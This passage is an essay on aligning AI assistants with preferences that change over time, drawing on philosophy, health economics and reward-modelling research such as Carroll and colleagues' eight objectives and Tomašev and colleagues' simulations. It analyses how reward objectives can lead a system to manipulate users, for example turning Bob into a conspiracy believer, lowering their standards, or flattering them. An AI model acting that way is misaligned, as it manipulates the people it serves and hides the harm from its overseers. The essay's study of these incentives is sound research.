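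A natural objection is that Roshni's grandmother held her wish until she died, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that each past self also held its values until it ceased to exist. That reply will persuade only those who accept that a person is made up of separate selves.

His definition of a sacrifice also excludes a lot. To prevent people from doing favours to create obligations, he says that an act is not a sacrifice if its intended result would repay the person who did it. Roshni's grandmother therefore made a sacrifice by teaching her only if the aim was to let Roshni choose, and an investment if the aim was to get her to university. By the same rule, someone who turned down a better job abroad to keep having dinner with friends has no claim on their later self, even if they cared about those dinners more than anyone.

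### Judging a life by how it feels to lead it

Bykvist avoids weights by counting only how people feel about a life while they are leading it, not how they would have felt if they had never led it. One of his numerical cases, applied here to friends and AI companions, shows a surprising consequence of his theory. Scores are positive if the person favours a life and negative if they oppose it.

| | Score for a life with friends | Score for a life with AI companions |
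|---|---|---|
| While living with friends | 0 | −2 |
| While living with AI companions | 8 | 6 |

Whichever of the two lives this person leads, they prefer the life with friends to the life with companions. Yet they would feel neutral about the life with friends while leading it, and positive about the life with companions while leading that. On Bykvist's view, only the life with companions is good for them. He concludes that we should give up the idea that people's preferences between two lives determine which is better for them. *Prudence for changing selves* (2006) applies the same test to what a person ought to do out of concern for their own good.

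The test is attractive because people have to live the life they choose. But it favours anything that makes people easier to please. In the table, living with companions raises the scores of both lives by 8 points without changing which one the person prefers. A company could pass Bykvist's test by making its users generally more content, even if they still wished they had kept their friends.

Bykvist's model also assumes that people keep the same attitudes throughout the life they lead. It can therefore help someone decide whether to start using a companion, but it gives no direct answer for a user whose standards changed halfway through.

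### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) argues for preserving existing valuable things even when something better could replace them. His reason is that we can value something as the particular thing it is, and not only for the value it contains. If you destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you treat the first only as a container for beauty. This reason for preserving things does not depend on what anyone's past self wanted.

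Cohen's bias towards what exists can be outweighed. Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a collection that includes Cohen's essay, expresses the bias as a bonus for whatever exists. If dinners with friends are worth 10 and get a bonus of 3, a replacement has to be worth more than 13. Bader objects that a replacement should get a bonus too, once it exists. Suppose AI companions worth only 8 have already replaced the dinners. The same bonus raises their value to 11, so returning to dinners worth 10 no longer seems justified.

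Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, illustrates a similar problem using All Souls, the Oxford college where Cohen worked. In the example, the college admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label, and we could reverse all this the next day. Cohen would surely want to, but his principle gives us some reason to preserve the new All Souls and none to restore the old one.

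On Samuel Scheffler's version, which Nebel also discusses, we have reason to preserve valuable things that we value. This makes the reason depend on present attitudes again. If people no longer value frank friends, this version gives them no reason to keep any. Like Cohen's principle, it is therefore more useful to a developer before a change than after.

### The dead should not bind the living

Thomas Jefferson gave the classic argument against letting earlier generations decide for later ones. In a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, he wrote that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning they may use it during their lives but not use it up. He argued that if one generation could run up debts for the next, the earth would belong to the dead.

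Jefferson calculated how long a generation's decisions should last. According to the mortality tables he used, half of the people over 21 at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Most of the adults who had agreed to a law would therefore be dead after about 19 years, and he concluded that every law and constitution should expire then. He thought the power to repeal old laws was not enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can prevent a repeal that most people want. An AI system's target can likewise stay in place when most users want it changed, if they have no practical way to change it.

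In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison accepted that nature gives the earth to the living, but only in its natural state. He argued that the dead improved it and that those who benefit from the improvements owe something in return. A debt incurred to repel an invasion, for example, also benefits people not yet born. Madison feared that if laws kept expiring, people would struggle over what should replace them and property would lose value. He preferred to assume that people consent to existing laws unless they object.

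Madison's argument resembles Pettigrew's Beneficiary Principle, since in both people owe something because they have benefited. Madison adds that the living should not owe more than the dead gave them. A generation that inherits good schools may have some duty to maintain them, but that hardly means the schools' founders can decide how teachers should word their criticism.

Jefferson objected only to the dead binding the living. The living can still learn from what the dead thought about friendship or frankness.

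### Valuing illness

Health economists have had to decide whose judgement counts when two groups value the same condition differently. They score each state of health on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. In a 1978 Canadian study by David Sackett and George Torrance, the public valued life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. Ten years on dialysis are worth 3.9 years in full health by the public's figure.

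The choice affects which treatments seem worth paying for.

| What the treatment does | Healthy years gained, public's value | Healthy years gained, patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Cures someone who would otherwise spend ten years on dialysis | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| Gives someone ten more years of life on dialysis | 3.9 | 5.6 |

Using patients' values makes it more worthwhile to keep them alive and less worthwhile to cure them. Neither set of values is always better for patients.

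England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence normally uses the public's values, because the public pays for the health service and anyone might need it. Patients may also have adapted by lowering their expectations, in which case their higher scores could hide a real loss. Sweden's agency for pharmaceutical benefits prefers the values of people who have the condition, because they know what it is like.

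Healthy people seem to overestimate how miserable illness will make them. Jason Riis and colleagues reported in 2005 that dialysis patients, asked about their mood at random moments over a week, were in about as good a mood as healthy people. The healthy people had expected the patients to be much less happy.

But patients' judgements can depend on their present state too. In 2006, Dylan Smith and colleagues reported on people who had once had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Those whose colostomy had been reversed valued life with one about as little as the general public did, and less than people who still had one. These former patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, so ignorance cannot easily explain their answer, although they might have misremembered.

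Developers should collect both values and calculate what each would imply. They have to choose between the two values only if the people who set the standard before chatbots would choose a different system from the people who have adapted to chatbots. In that case, developers should say whose judgement prevailed and why, as the health agencies do.

### Advance directives in dementia

An advance directive records what medical treatment a person wants if they later become unable to decide. Directives are controversial in cases of dementia because the patient may later seem to want something else. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease. She spent her days painting, listening to music and turning the pages of mystery novels in no particular order, and she seemed very happy. Dworkin imagined that she had earlier signed a directive refusing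 treatment for any other life-threatening illness. If she got pneumonia, should doctors let her die?

Dworkin thought the directive should take precedence. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life successful as a whole. Margo still had experiences to enjoy, but she could no longer form a view of her life as a whole, as she could when she signed the directive. He argued that respecting her autonomy therefore meant letting her earlier self decide how her life should end.

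Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people never form such a clear view of their lives. Those who sign directives often know little about dementia and may wrongly expect to be miserable. People who can still make decisions are free to change their minds when they learn more, but Margo has lost that chance. Above all, Dresser argued that Margo is a person with interests now, and that the state should protect those interests.

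The law has not consistently favored either earlier or later preferences. In England, an advance refusal of treatment becomes invalid if the person has done anything clearly inconsistent with it remaining their fixed decision. In the Netherlands, the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that doctors may, under strict conditions, follow an earlier written request for euthanasia from a patient with advanced dementia.

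Even Dworkin's argument gives little support for overriding ordinary users' current preferences in favor of their earlier ones. He thought an earlier decision remained in force because nobody capable of making a new one had cancelled it. Alice is capable, so on his view as well as Dresser's, she can cancel her diet. Her assistant could remind her why she made the first request, and perhaps suggest waiting an hour if she had asked it to. The case for holding her to the diet would be stronger if she could no longer understand what she was cancelling.

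### From one person to whole generations

Dworkin's argument depends on people's right to shape their own lives, and an earlier generation has no such right over the lives of later people. Someone who objected in 1936 to married women taking paid work had a preference about how other people should live, and that preference gives women today no reason to stay at home.

Parfit describes a version of the desire theory that counts only desires about one's own life, which helps to separate such preferences from stronger ones. If someone spends fifty years trying to save Venice and a flood destroys it after their death, then on this theory their life went less well because their life's work was in vain. Someone who merely liked Venice has lost nothing. Similarly, a teacher who spent a career building a school where pupils learn to take criticism might have some claim that it should survive, while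 a contemporary who just preferred blunt people would have none. Parfit thinks it is defensible either to accept or to deny that events after death can make a life go worse.

Pettigrew is more confident that we can benefit the dead, at least by bringing about something that they valued throughout their lives and that was permissible to value. He also extends the Beneficiary Principle to harm, so that people who benefit from a past injustice, such as the slave trade, should give some weight to the preferences of its victims, who would probably have wanted their descendants to do well. By this argument, the earlier people with the strongest claim may be those who lost most from a change, and old records often leave them out.

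The comparison with health values fails for a different reason. Dialysis patients can compare their lives now with being healthy, at least from memory. Once everyone who knew life before chatbots has died, nobody will be able to compare life with and without AI that way. The earlier and later generations can only imagine each other's lives, as healthy people can only guess what dialysis is like. That is a reason to distrust both generations' comparisons and rely more on what each reports about the life it led.

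A weighted average of past and present preferences does not solve the problem either. Within one life, we could ask the person what weight to give their past self. No single person can speak for two generations, so the living would have to set the weight for both. If developers weighted everyone who ever lived equally, the preferences of the dead would usually outweigh those of the living.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems be aligned with standards appropriate to their social roles rather than with anyone's preferences, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. The dead can't negotiate, but someone could still present their views. For example, they could show people who have only known agreeable assistants what candid ones were like and how their users fared. If those people still prefer the agreeable kind, an earlier generation's preference alone is not enough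 to overrule them.

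## Writing the choice into the system's objective

After deciding how much authority earlier preferences deserve, a developer has to build that decision into the system's training target. The target has to specify whether the judgement that counts at each moment is that of the user as they were, as they are, or as they would have been. Developers make this choice when they pick a training method, even if they never think about it.

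Carroll and colleagues built a formal model for comparing such choices and used it to examine eight objectives, including some that resemble current training methods. They found that each can either reward influence people would object to or restrict the system to very few actions.

### A model in which preferences can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the total score over a horizon of H steps.

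Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in. Each state of mind θ covers anything that affects the person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the system takes action a.
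- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state of mind θ would give to that step.

A person can judge steps that happen while they are in a different state of mind. For example, someone can object today to being manipulated next year, even if they would be happy about it then. The developer therefore has to choose which θ to use to score each step. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ the person could reach.

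To define influence, they compare a policy π with a policy of doing nothing, π₀. The natural evolution of the person's preferences is the sequence of states of mind they would go through under π₀, or the probabilities of the different sequences if chance plays a part. The policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π₀).

An objective creates an incentive for influence if all of its best policies influence people. This includes influence that is a side effect of pursuing an unrelated goal. The influence isn't necessarily bad, since a good mathematics tutor also influences pupils.

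The model assumes that the developer knows all of the person's reward functions and how they change. Nobody knows this, but the assumption makes the results more worrying, because the problems below remain even with perfect information.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the two actions as follows.

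| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the developer has Bob score each step by the preferences he has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. If Bob starts in his natural state, doing nothing for H steps scores 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 at the first step, because Bob in his natural state hates them, and 100 at each of the remaining H − 1 steps. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200, which is larger than 10H when H is at least 3.

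| Horizon | Do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He will be sincerely satisfied afterwards, so the developer will not be able to detect the problem from his later ratings.

The higher total shows that Bob is better off only if 100 points from influenced Bob are worth the same as 100 points from natural Bob, and we have no obvious way to check that. If natural Bob knew how the developer would use his scores, he could also raise his objection from −100 to −10,000, and influenced Bob could respond with a larger number.

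Adding up real-time scores can go wrong even when a person's different selves agree. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, influence makes a person score more generously.

| | System does nothing | System influences the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person before influence | 5 | 0 |
| Person after influence | 25 | 20 |

Both selves prefer the system to do nothing, by 5 points. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 50, while influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at the last scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system does what neither self wants because the influenced person rates everything higher. People whose standards have fallen also rate everything higher, so a system can earn more real-time reward by lowering standards.

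### Fixing the preferences at the start

An obvious precaution is to record people's preferences before the system can affect them and score every step by that record. This works if Bob is in his natural state when the developer records his preferences. Ten steps of doing nothing then score 100, and ten steps of conspiracy theories score −1,000.

But if Bob is already a believer at that point, ten steps of conspiracy theories score 1,000 and doing nothing scores −1,000. If he later changes his mind by chance and asks the system to stop, the recorded preferences still set the score, so the best policy is to show him more conspiracy theories until he believes again. Optimizing for initial preferences locks in whatever state the person was in when the developer recorded them, which is a serious weakness if their baseline had already shifted.

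Lock-in can also prevent harmless discoveries. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player at first cares only about delivering finished soups, but would come to enjoy putting onions in pots after trying it. A robot that maximises the player's initial preferences has a reason to block the player from picking up an onion, even when picking one up would improve the team's score.

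Retraining on fresh preferences may not help if the system has shaped those preferences. If it has kept Bob a believer all year, he will tell the developer again that he wants conspiracy theories, and the new target will match the old one. Retraining helps only if something other than the system has changed his mind, or if the developer also asks people whom the system has not influenced.

Optimising for a person's initial preferences can even move them out of the state in which they held those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even though as a poet he scores every step −10.

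### Eight objectives compared

The table covers all eight objectives. Its last column applies each one to a case where people's baseline has shifted, which the original comparison does not discuss.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge each step | What can go wrong | Effect of a shifted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | The system gains by making people easier to please | Counts lower standards as success |
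| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing | Lets the shifted self judge the whole period, including the shift |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Lock-in, and possibly a miserable person | Preserves whichever baseline held at the start |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have been at that step without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on their natural course | Ignores shifts the system causes but follows all others |
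| Constrained real-time reward | The person as they are at that step, but the system may not alter their natural evolution | Often allows nothing but inaction | Prevents new shifts by the system and leaves old ones in place |
| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, for the next step only | Some influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable | Follows the shift one step at a time |
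| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still move people away from those preferences | Can hold a recovered earlier standard, if the developer chooses it |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable self, each of whom must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Often allows nothing but inaction | Gives old and new selves a veto, so an existing loss may remain |

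Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to real-time reward. Ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. It also resembles myopic reward if we count a whole reply as one step. In Bob's case, final reward favours manipulation even with a horizon of one step, because showing him conspiracy theories earns 100 by the preferences he has afterwards, while doing nothing earns 10.

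These matches are approximate because a real reward model combines ratings from many people in many states of mind. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the result is a privileged reward based on an arbitrary mixture, and a system that maximises it may be maximising preferences that no actual person holds.

Myopic reward removes a system's incentive to make users easier to satisfy in the future, but it still rewards clickbait, which works immediately and loses users' trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon also lets a system learn slower kinds of influence, such as getting users into a habit.

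It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender chooses only the next video, picking the one it predicts will lead to the most viewing over the whole session. If the developer keeps retraining it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

No objective based on scores alone can be right in every case. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores a nudge −100 when tired and 100 when energised. Her other scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, at least sometimes, but would not want the recommender to convert Bob. Any rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike, so the developer needs further information, such as whether the person would be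 healthier or better informed afterwards.

### Judging by how people would have changed

Natural-shift reward is the most promising of the eight for someone worried about both lock-in and manipulation. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time without the system:

total = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π₀) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

Suppose Alice would have had a 60% chance of abandoning her diet by March without an assistant. In March, the assistant gives 60% of the weight to the preferences she would have after abandoning the diet and 40% to those she would have if she were still on it. The assistant gains nothing by talking her out of the diet, because the weights depend on what would have happened without the assistant. She can still change her mind in the ordinary way, and the assistant's target changes when she does.

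The rule protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, but it doesn't protect Derek. Left alone, Derek would go on wanting to be a poet without ever becoming one. The system scores every step by the preferences he would have had in that case, so it pushes the real Derek into poetry and keeps him there even though he hates it. Under this rule, the user's actual feelings can therefore count for nothing.

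The rule also prevents the system from helping people change. Left alone, Diana would stay tired, and she dislikes nudges when she is tired, so the trainer never nudges her. Yet people often pay for tutors and therapists because they want habits and attitudes they would not acquire alone. Preferences can also get worse naturally. If friends stop being candid for reasons unrelated to AI and people get used to it, a system with this objective will follow their changed preferences.

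The system's behavior depends on the date from which the developer measures natural evolution. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories but would recover by tomorrow if left alone. The system scores today's step by the preferences he has as a believer and tomorrow's by those he would have after recovering, so its best plan is to show him conspiracy theories today and stop tomorrow. But showing them today keeps him a believer. If the system replans tomorrow and measures natural evolution from that day, it will again decide to stop a day later, and it will never stop. Carroll and colleagues' results for systems that keep replanning show this pattern. A developer can avoid it by measuring natural evolution from one fixed date, before the influence began.

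### When no world without AI remains

Even with a fixed date, nobody can observe how the same person would have changed without AI. Comparison groups help much less once almost everyone uses it, because observing a person who gives up their assistant doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had started using one.

Carroll and colleagues accept that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. Researchers have compared the effects of social media with those of reverse-chronological feeds, random recommendations, and no platform at all, but these comparisons answer different questions. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

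A developer could instead extend the trend from before chatbots. Suppose 55% of people preferred frank feedback in 2022 and 35% do in 2030.

| Assumed trend without AI | Expected share in 2030 | Shift attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 55% | 20 points |
| Down 1 point a year | 47% | 12 points |
| Down 2 points a year | 39% | 4 points |

If the older surveys were few and small, they might fit all three trends about equally well. The uncertainty also grows every year. The highest and lowest estimates of the natural share would be 16 points apart in 2030 and 36 points apart by 2040.

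A later starting date can hide much of the shift. Suppose the share had already fallen to 45% by 2026, and the developer extends the middle trend from there. The expected share in 2030 is then 41%, and the shift attributed to AI is 6 points instead of 12. This is the usual shifting-baseline error, but it is harder to notice in a formula.

A more modest reference point is another system or a human in the same job. Kanwal and Tran let the developer choose the reference, and suggest that for education it might be a human tutor. We can observe human tutors, and trials can still compare one assistant with another, but neither comparison measures the overall effect of AI. Human tutors will also use AI and get used to it, so the developer should record how they teach now rather than rely on how they teach in 2040.

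### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts influence if all of the person's possible selves would welcome it. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that a person in state of mind θ expects from policy π. The policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ.

"Pareto" adds that the developer should choose, from the policies that pass, one that cannot be made better for one self without becoming worse for another.

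The rule does allow some influence. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so an assistant may encourage either career. For Bob, the rule allows only inaction, because natural Bob would veto even a single conspiracy theory.

Applied to frankness, the rule may favour a compromise. Suppose a user's selves before and after a baseline shift score four possibilities like this.

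| | No assistant | Blunt assistant | Flattering assistant | Gentle assistant that names serious flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self before the shift | 5 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Self after the shift | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

The later self vetoes the blunt assistant and the earlier self vetoes the flattering one. Both prefer the gentle assistant to none, so the developer can build it. The rule compares each self's scores only with that self's score for having no assistant, so nobody has to decide how much weight each self deserves or whether their scores are on the same scale.

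The rule is not fully neutral, because it gives inaction a special status. Influenced Bob scores ten steps of inaction at −1,000 but cannot veto it. If people have already lost something, a system needs the consent of selves who no longer miss it before restoring it, but needs no one's consent to leave things as they are. Under the reversal test, defenders of the rule would have to explain why the present state deserves this protection.

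The rule gives a veto to every self that some policy of the system could produce. A more persuasive system can produce more and stranger selves, any of which could object to a useful policy. But someone who grew up with agreeable assistants may never have been able to reach their grandparents' standard, in which case the rule gives no veto to a self who holds it. Carroll and colleagues note that a developer may add such unreachable selves to the test, which makes it stricter. This could give a recovered earlier standard a veto, although the previous section gave reasons to doubt that the dead should have one.

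Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues agree that it is very conservative, but suggest that if no other policy passes, the developer should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system. That advice comes too late for an assistant that millions of people already rely on. Withdrawing the assistant would be a drastic change for them, and some would probably consider it an action rather than inaction.

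### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid choosing between selves. They argue that preferences are a reasonable target only for systems with a narrow task, such as planning a trip, and that a general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. In their view, much existing training already works this way, since developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether they enjoyed it. The ratings are then evidence about a standard, which raters can misjudge.

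They describe how a good assistant would behave. It would not assume it knows what the person wants, or that what they want in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it would help the person decide without pretending to know which option is best. It would put the person's values ahead of a passing request, and let those values change through reflection and experience without manipulating them. It would also refuse to harm other people.

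Diana's and Bob's cases have identical scores, but we can distinguish them by each system's role, which is part of what the scores leave out. Diana's trainer may push her because pushing people is part of a trainer's job, and she presumably knew that when she signed up. Bob never asked his recommender to change what he believes.

A role with a clear purpose can also withstand a shift in preferences. If a tutor's job is to teach pupils to solve fraction problems on their own, the standard does not fall when pupils come to prefer being given the answers. The proposal is weakest for a general assistant, whose job is much vaguer. The wording of a rule such as "be honest but tactful" can stay the same while people's idea of tact changes. Raters who have grown used to flattery may apply the rule in good faith and still mark down an answer that earlier raters would have found polite.

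The ban on manipulation raises a similar difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the assistant to permit acceptable kinds of value change but do not say exactly which kinds those are. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether months of encouragement from a chatbot count as support or pressure.

They propose that everyone with a stake negotiate the standards. This has practical advantages, because companies and users with different values can agree on a limited set of rules more easily than on how to weigh everyone's preferences. When real agreement is impossible, they suggest using rules that people would hypothetically agree to. But people who have always had agreeable assistants may agree to different rules from people who remember candid ones. The developer would have to decide which of them to imagine negotiating, and so would face the choice between selves again.

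### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran take the opposite approach and make preference change itself the thing to control. They call this constructive alignment. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being over a whole period, but only by policies that meet five conditions:

- Inner coherence: the person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values should not be in lasting conflict.
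- Reflective endorsement: looking back from the end of the period, the person should not regret how it went.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences should stay close to where a reference policy would have taken them.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that affect the person's preferences should not get worse.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

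Epistemic integrity applies to forgotten baselines. If a user wrongly believes that assistants have always agreed with everyone, the system should not reinforce the error and may correct it. The condition covers only facts, so it does not apply to a user who remembers candid assistants but now dislikes them.

Some of the other conditions are too easy to satisfy. Suppose a user values candid friends but spends every evening with a flattering companion chatbot. Their inner coherence is low because their habits conflict with their values. It would rise if they went back to their friends, but it would rise just as much if they stopped valuing candour, so measuring conflict alone wouldn't show which had happened. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because once Bob has been influenced, he will look back and approve.

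Bounded influence could catch Bob's case. Let θ_t be the person's preferences at step t, π the system's policy and π₀ the reference. The gap at that step is

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀]),

where E is the expected value and d is some measure of distance. Kanwal and Tran limit both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. They intend the limit at each step to slow down change, but the formula limits how far preferences may be from the reference, however quickly they got there.

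Using expected values also hides some kinds of influence. Suppose that under the reference policy everyone would score 5 on a 0-to-10 scale for liking frankness. A system that moves half of them to 2 and half to 8 leaves the average at 5, so the gap is zero. Comparing the full distributions would reveal the split. A developer also has to avoid resetting the reference each year to people's current preferences, because the permitted shifts would then add up, as the unnoticed 8% losses did from cohort to cohort.

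Kanwal and Tran leave the main choices open, including how to measure distance, how much change to allow, and which reference to use. They acknowledge that a reference without intervention is unsuitable when people are already on a course that involves addiction, discrimination or violence, because they may need to change. Their framework usefully requires developers to state these choices but offers little help in making them. They also argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a spreadsheet assistant would need far less scrutiny than a companion that remembers everything a user has told it.

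### What developers say they are aiming for

The Model Spec is a public document that OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In describing it, OpenAI compares its models to "a high-integrity human assistant" that should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. This is closest to a role-based standard, and much of it could have come from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' sketch.

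OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. Where a user can override a default, the present user decides, as under myopic reward. Alice, for example, could cancel her diet. This respects her autonomy but gives little protection to someone whose standard has shifted without their noticing. If they now find criticism harsh and ask for less of it, a system that simply follows the latest instruction will comply, and they will become even less used to hearing it.

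Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts a user's reliance on the assistant if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming. Apart from the role the constitution describes, this test is closest to privileged reward, because it gives authority to a more thoughtful version of the user. It can rule out reliance that people would be ashamed of on reflection. But nobody can ask that more thoughtful user, so the system has to guess what they would say.

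Reflection is also limited by what a person knows. Someone who has never had a candid friend may think carefully about relying on a chatbot for company and sincerely endorse it. The test would be stronger if the imagined user also knew what earlier users had wanted and how their friendships had gone. This is one use for the records and old ratings developers can collect.

A published standard affects behaviour only as far as training and product design follow it. OpenAI says it cannot deal with every risk through model behaviour alone. Kanwal and Tran's model similarly separates what a system does from how designers present it. A company could train an assistant to encourage independence and then add notifications that bring users back every evening. A reward signal based on users' clicks can also work against the standard, as it probably did with GPT-4o. To find out which of the eight objectives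 a system comes closest to, we would have to know whose ratings the developer trained it on, when those people gave them, and how the system had already affected their standards.

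## Updating the target without losing the earlier standard

Suppose a developer builds a 2026 standard of frankness into an assistant, and by 2030 users want something gentler. If the developer never updates the target, the assistant will hold people to old values, just as a target fixed in 1936 would have held working wives to the attitudes of that year. But a developer who updates it whenever preferences change will accept changes for the worse along with the good ones, and the records will show only satisfied users.

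Keeping the target fixed at people's initial preferences causes the first failure even with a single user. Recent models describe what happens when a whole population uses assistants that keep learning.

### A model of users, assistants and a changing world

Tomašev and colleagues simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. They represent values as lists of numbers and keep track of three such lists:

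- V is what the user values.
- M is the assistant's picture of what the user values.
- E is the environment, meaning the values that would serve the user best in present conditions.

The assistant updates its picture at each step by moving part of the way towards the user:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t).

With the default λ of 0.1, it closes a tenth of the gap each time.

The user's values change for four reasons: random exploration, the influence of friends, the influence of the assistant, and learning from experience. Exploration averages out to zero, and the influence of friends cancels out across a population that faces the same environment. That leaves

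V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t)).

Here w is how fast the user learns from experience, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards M, its picture of them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in these equations it measures the assistant's influence on the user. Because M is an average of the user's past values, the assistant always pulls the user back towards those values.

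Now let the environment move at a steady speed v. Eventually the user and the assistant move at that speed too, and the gaps between them stay constant. We can find the gaps in three steps:

1. The assistant's picture moves by λ(V − M) per step. This has to equal v, so V − M = v/λ.
2. The user moves by w(E − V) − α(V − M) per step, which also has to equal v.
3. Putting the first result into the second gives w(E − V) = v + αv/λ, so the user's lag is E − V = (α + λ)v/(λw).

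The table uses the default values λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, with an illustrative drift of 0.002 per step.

| AI influence (α) | User's lag | The same lag in steps | Assistant's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 (the default) | 0.08 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 | 0.26 |

People hold the values that suited the world 20 steps ago when AI has no influence on them, and 120 steps ago when its influence is strong. An assistant that learns faster reduces this lag. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag in the last row from 0.24 to 0.08, though no value of λ can bring it below 0.04.

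Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, extreme change in the environment. People under weak AI influence (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those under strong influence (α = 0.5) were still badly adapted when the simulation ended 120 steps later. They describe this second group as trapped, but prove in the appendix that the system always settles eventually. By the equations above, about 37% of the gap would remain after 120 steps with α = 0.5, and about 6% with α = 0.1. In this model, people under strong influence therefore recover slowly from a single shock but are not permanently locked in.

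### The trust trap

In the model, people decide whether to use an assistant by how closely it agrees with them:

probability of use = exp(−γ × (V − M)²),

with γ set to 5. The gap between user and assistant is v/λ, or 0.02 in every row of the table. People therefore use the assistant 99.8% of the time whether they are 0.04 behind the world or 0.24 behind it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap: user and assistant agree with each other while both fall behind. If people judged the assistant by its distance from the environment instead, use in the last row would drop to about 71%. A developer who monitors only usage would see no difference between the first row and the last.

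Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape because it hides disagreement. If a user's values suddenly move 0.8 away from the assistant's estimate of them, the formula gives a 4% probability of use. If flattery hides 90% of the squared gap, the probability rises to 73%.

In the model, however, the probability of use affects how many tasks people delegate but does not appear in the equation for their values, so the assistant still influences the values of people who give it up as strongly as before. This omission hardly matters under steady drift, when almost everyone keeps using the assistant. After a shock, it probably makes recovery look slower than it would be, since people who noticed the mismatch and stopped using the assistant would escape that influence.

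Two extensions of the model make the lag worse or harder to see. In one, the assistant also filters what users learn about the world. If half of what they learn comes through it, the lag at the default α rises from 0.08 to 0.18. In the other, institutions follow public opinion, so people who lag behind also slow the environment down. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.05, the environment changes at half its outside pace with no AI influence, a third with α = 0.1, and a seventh with α = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". Because the environment changes more slowly, the user's lag at α = 0.5 is only about 0.03, compared with 0.24 in the original model. Someone who measured only the lag would wrongly conclude that things had improved.

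### When the environment is getting worse
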